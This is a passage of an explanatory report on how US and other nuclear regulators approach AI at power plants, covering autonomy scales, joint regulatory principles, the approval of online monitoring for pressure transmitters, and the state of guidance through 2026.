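The NRC's 2023 *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* contains a provisional scale of how much a plant leaves to AI. Higher levels involve less human oversight and may need closer regulatory scrutiny. The examples here apply the scale to the three tools.

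| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | An operator reads a gauge and logs the value |
| 1, insight | Helps people with work that would not affect plant safety, security or control | Software recommends stock levels for ordinary parts |
| 2, collaboration | Makes recommendations that could affect safety, which a person checks and carries out | A detector warns an engineer about a cooling pump |
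| 3, operation | Makes decisions and acts under human supervision | A program orders spares for safety equipment while a buyer supervises |
| 4, fully autonomous | Acts and adapts without relying on human oversight | A self-adjusting detector trips a safety pump with nobody supervising |

An automated fire watch is hard to place on this scale. A person checks each alarm the camera raises, which fits level 2. But nobody checks when there is no alarm, so the plant is in effect relying on the software alone to rule out a fire, which is closer to level 3 or 4. Since a missed fire is more dangerous than a false alarm, a plant should choose the level based on what people do when the tool raises no alarm. The same applies to an anomaly detector that replaces a scheduled test.

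The scale also combines two separate questions: how independently the AI works and how much harm it could do. A program that ordered light bulbs by itself would not clearly fit any level, because level 1 assumes that a person makes the decision and levels 2 to 4 concern plant safety.

The NRC distinguishes automation from autonomy. An automated system follows fixed rules, such as a reactor protection system that acts when a measurement crosses a set limit. In an autonomous system, training on data determines both when the system acts and what it does. A neural network that opened a sprinkler valve would fall between the two, because training would determine when it acted but engineers would have fixed the action.

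### Principles from three regulators

In September 2024 the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which Dennis (2025) outlines in *Artificial Intelligence Preparedness*. The joint paper categorises AI by the significance of a failure as well as by autonomy, so it can account for the light-bulb program, which is highly autonomous but could do little harm. A program that only recommends stock levels for emergency generators would have low autonomy, but its mistakes could matter a great deal.

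The regulators wrote principles partly because AI had few agreed standards. The principles start from existing safety and security engineering. For a fire camera, that would include redundancy and independence, which Idaho National Laboratory applied to vision systems in 2021. Dennis, a data scientist at the NRC, called current engineering principles "a perfect starting point" in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*.

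Human and organisational factors are another of the paper's main subjects. The Salem plant would need to consider whether engineers still check the pump when they trust the program, and who has the authority to overrule the program.

The paper also covers the AI's architecture and lifecycle management. MeriTalk reports that the regulators call for a modular approach, continuous monitoring and sound data. A modular design makes it easier to test or replace the learned part without changing the rest of the system. Retraining is harder to manage, and the regulators admit that the pace of AI development is "somewhat antithetical to the slow and methodical change process" in the nuclear industry.

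Medical regulators in the same three countries have published principles for a possible solution, called a predetermined change control plan. In it, the developer describes future changes and the tests each new version must pass. A nuclear plant could use such a plan to add welding pictures to a fire detector's training data without seeking a completely new approval. The plan would need to include a test for fires beside welders.

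Finally, the regulators expect developers to document why the AI is safe and secure. In Britain this belongs in the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a plant is safe. For a fire camera, the argument might be that it detects fires at least as quickly as an hourly patrol. Staged fires would support this only for the conditions tested, so the safety case would also have to cover what protects the plant in darkness or when the lens is dirty.

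The joint paper offers high-level principles without specific regulatory steps, so it sets no maximum miss rate or minimum number of tests. The NRC's 1992 letter on the FitzPatrick camera had the same limitation.

A developer and a regulator can work out the missing detail in a regulatory sandbox, where they examine a proposed use together before anyone applies for approval. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Environment Agency ran a pilot sandbox for AI in 2023. The International Atomic Energy Agency brings together operators, regulators and suppliers in a network called ISOP, which has a working group on AI. According to Dennis, the network supports existing plants and those due to start within about five years. Its publications and webinars can inform national regulators but do not bind them.

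### A precedent for relying on automated monitoring

A pressure transmitter turns a pressure into an electrical signal. Plants also use transmitters that measure pressure differences to determine flows and water levels. The protection system uses many of these signals to trigger a reactor shutdown, so a transmitter that drifts could delay a shutdown.

Technicians traditionally calibrate the transmitters during refuelling outages. However, about 90 per cent of the instruments stay in calibration for longer than a typical fuel cycle, according to data in NRC's 2021 *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS), which specialises in plant instruments, proposed using readings from the running plant to find the instruments that need attention.

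Plants usually have several transmitters measuring the same thing. The AMS method subtracts their average from each reading:

*d*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − (1/*n*) Σⱼ *x*ⱼ

Here *x*ᵢ is the reading from transmitter *i*, *n* is the number of transmitters and *d*ᵢ is the deviation. If the deviation exceeds a limit, technicians check that transmitter by the usual method at a later outage.

The formula shows that the method becomes less reliable as more transmitters drift together. If one of four transmitters drifts upwards by 1 unit, the average rises by 0.25 and the transmitter's deviation is 0.75. If two drift by the same amount, their deviations are +0.5 and the healthy pair's are −0.5, so staff can see a disagreement but cannot tell which pair is right. If all four drift by the same amount, every deviation is zero and the software detects no fault.

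### The evidence behind the approval

AMS used earlier studies that identified 35 ways in which three types of transmitter could fail. Monitoring for drift could reveal 31 of them. Three of the other four were a change in the thickness of the internal fluid, counted once for each type of transmitter. The fourth was blocked holes in one type, which could slow its response. NRC staff noted that ordinary calibration would not reveal these four problems either, so the new method would not make detection worse. AMS also proposed analysing small fluctuations in the signals to find transmitters that respond slowly.

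The best evidence came from Sizewell B in England, which used both methods at the same time. Online monitoring and manual calibration agreed in 81.8 per cent of cases. In 17.7 per cent, monitoring flagged a transmitter that needed no adjustment. In the remaining 0.5 per cent, manual calibration found a problem that monitoring missed.

The 0.5 per cent is a share of all calibrations, so it is not the miss rate. To estimate the miss rate, suppose that 10 per cent of the transmitters really needed adjustment, as in the data AMS cited from elsewhere. For every 1,000 calibrations, the results would be:

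| Monitoring result | Needed adjustment | Did not need adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 177 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 723 |

The miss rate would then be 5 per cent and the false-alarm rate about 20 per cent. The plant would calibrate 272 transmitters instead of 1,000, plus any that needed it for other reasons. AMS considered the misses acceptable because conventional calibration would normally produce more human errors and bad calibrations over the same period.

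The NRC still questioned some of the evidence. AMS's *Online Monitoring Technology to Extend Calibration Intervals of Nuclear Plant Pressure Transmitters* (2021), a set of replies to the agency, includes a question about a small number of cases of non-conservative drift, meaning drift in the direction that weakens protection.

The staff also asked for evidence about transmitters drifting together. AMS supplied comparisons covering hundreds of transmitters, none of which showed this kind of drift, and Sizewell B had found none over many fuel cycles. As a safeguard, the method still requires the plant to calibrate at least one transmitter in each group at a fixed maximum interval, which is shorter for groups that seem more likely to drift together.

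This calibration also links the group's readings to an accepted measurement standard, which is needed because four transmitters can agree closely and all be wrong. The NRC had raised the issue in an earlier review and later asked AMS how the new method would deal with it.

A plant at steady power uses only part of a transmitter's range. The pressure that triggers a shutdown may lie outside that part, so good agreement at normal pressure doesn't prove that the transmitter will be accurate at the trigger pressure. The method therefore also uses data from start-up and shutdown. If there is still too little evidence for an instrument, the plant must keep calibrating it on a fixed schedule.

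### From approval to use at plants

The NRC completed its final evaluation on 11 August 2021, about 13 months after AMS applied. The approval covers a topical report, so each plant still needs its own licence amendment. Under the draft evaluation, a plant must propose changes to its technical specifications and explain how it will apply the backstop. It must also initially attribute any error to the transmitter, even if another instrument in the same circuit might be responsible. If the plant has stopped testing how fast its transmitters respond, it must check that its reasons for stopping still hold. If it wants to set the deviation limit differently, it must explain how.

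The NRC had already accepted online monitoring for the same purpose in 2000, subject to 14 conditions. Shumaker explains in *Resolving the Regulatory Issues with Implementation of Online Monitoring Technologies* that the industry did not use the method because it found a few of the conditions too restrictive and expensive. Shumaker works for AMS, which wanted to sell a replacement, but the lack of use suggests that the conditions were a real obstacle.

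Vogtle in Georgia was the first plant to use the newer approval. The NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2022) lists a meeting that September about the owner's plan to add an online monitoring programme to the technical specifications for two reactors. AMS later announced that the NRC had approved the change. In a separate, undated statement, AMS counts approvals for six reactors and applications for 11 more.

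Florida Power & Light's *Fleet License Amendment Request 25-01* (2025), submitted in October, requests the same change for seven more reactors at four plants. It covers transmitters that help shut down the reactor, start emergency systems and inform operators after an accident. The plants would not be physically changed. Software would help decide when to calibrate the transmitters, and technicians would still calibrate them.

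### Why an average had an easier path than a neural network

The evidence the NRC relied on in its evaluation would be much harder to produce for a neural network, though the evaluation doesn't make this comparison. Reviewers can work out from the formula that the average cannot detect drift shared by all the transmitters, and they can require a backstop for that problem. They have no similar way to calculate which fires a neural network will miss.

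The average also needs no training data. When the plant changes power, all the transmitters in a group should show the same change, so their deviations from the average should stay small. The 2019 neural network at Cooper, by contrast, missed the second fan failure because it had no suitable examples of three fans running.

A technician can check whether the software was right about a transmitter by calibrating the instrument against a standard, and Sizewell B did this often enough to compare the two methods. A plant has too few real fires to test a fire detector in the same way.

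False alarms are also less of a burden with the transmitter method. Its estimated false-alarm rate is close to that of the 2020 Cooper detector, but each false alarm at Cooper would have created extra work. With transmitters, the method mainly affects what technicians do at the next outage, and a false alarm leads to a calibration that the old schedule would have required anyway.

A neural network that monitors pumps could follow part of the same route. A plant could run it alongside the existing tests for several fuel cycles, compare the results, and then test the pumps less often rather than stop testing them. The plant could measure the miss rate only if faults occurred in that period, and healthy pumps may have very few. For a fire camera, tests with staged fires would have to replace most of this trial period, with occasional human patrols as a backstop.

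### Where the rules stood in December 2026

An NRC working group considered nine ways to respond to the gap assessment. In September 2025 Dennis reported that the group preferred guidance such as staff reports, interim guidance, a desk guide for staff or one general regulatory guide for AI. Its least preferred options included making no changes, relying on industry standards, revising the old guides one by one and writing new regulations. The group recommended starting with specific uses, such as online monitoring, and choosing a suitable form of guidance for each.

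In the project most relevant to anomaly detection, Argonne and Sandia national laboratories are working with the NRC on a trial safety analysis of machine-learning software that monitors equipment. NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* lists a March 2026 presentation of the draft report. Dennis had said that a research letter based on this work would give options for evaluating several kinds of AI. The letter could help applicants, but NRC research does not create legal requirements.

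As of November 2025, the NRC planned to develop its regulatory framework further over the next 12 months (NRC, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). It held its seventh public AI workshop on 15 September 2026. The workshop was to include updates on the NRC's readiness to regulate AI, demonstrations of its own AI tools and discussion of safe use by industry (NRC, 2026).

NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), updated on 4 November, lists the workshop, a steering committee and a 2025 AI strategy among the agency's achievements, but no new guide on how a plant should prove that a learned model is safe. The agency began replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" after an executive order of 29 September 2026. The new term refers to the same technologies, so it does not change what a plant must prove.

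The NRC is also working with French and German organisations on a method for evaluating software that analyses text for regulators. Its part of the project concerns reports of events at nuclear plants. The results may help with document-search tools, but they will be of little help with tools that use cameras or pump sensors.

In the European Union, the AI Act could add requirements to those of nuclear regulators. It classes AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply. An automated fire watch at a power plant could well fall into this class, since the Act's introductory text gives fire-alarm control in data centres as an example of a safety component. An anomaly detector that protects safety equipment might also qualify, while software that recommends ordinary spare parts probably would not. The Act exempts some AI that only prepares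 information for a human assessment, which could cover purely advisory tools. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so they do not yet apply.

### Are the existing rules enough?

The case for keeping the existing regulations is fairly strong. At the event Nextgov covered, Dennis said the regulations are "fairly flexible enough to adapt" to AI, and the gap assessment found few direct conflicts. The NRC approved both the FitzPatrick camera and the transmitter method without first writing new regulations. At the 2024 workshop, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, argued for a flexible framework that would encourage innovation while keeping AI safe and transparent.

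New regulations could also come too early. *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, found that plants were using AI only for work that is not safety-related. It favoured guidance over new rules because guidance would add less regulatory uncertainty. Regulators writing detailed rules now would have little experience of safety-related AI to draw on. The 14 conditions of 2000 also show that even an approval can be too costly to use.

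But flexible rules leave a lot for each applicant to work out. Dennis also warned that it becomes more complicated to show that AI is explainable enough to meet the standards. SwRI found that the guides generally contained too little about how to evaluate AI calculations, and the working group's least preferred options included leaving the guidance unchanged. At the 2024 workshop, industry representatives asked the NRC to consider sandboxes for safety-related AI, which suggests they wanted more help than the existing rules provide.

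The two sides disagree less than it may seem, because the regulations can be adequate even if the guidance is not. A plant that wants to replace a fire watch already has a legal route, but it has no agreed way to choose the test fires, set an acceptable miss rate or decide when retraining the model requires a new review. The NRC could settle these points in guidance without changing the regulations, and a pilot at one plant would let it find out which conditions are practical before applying them more widely.
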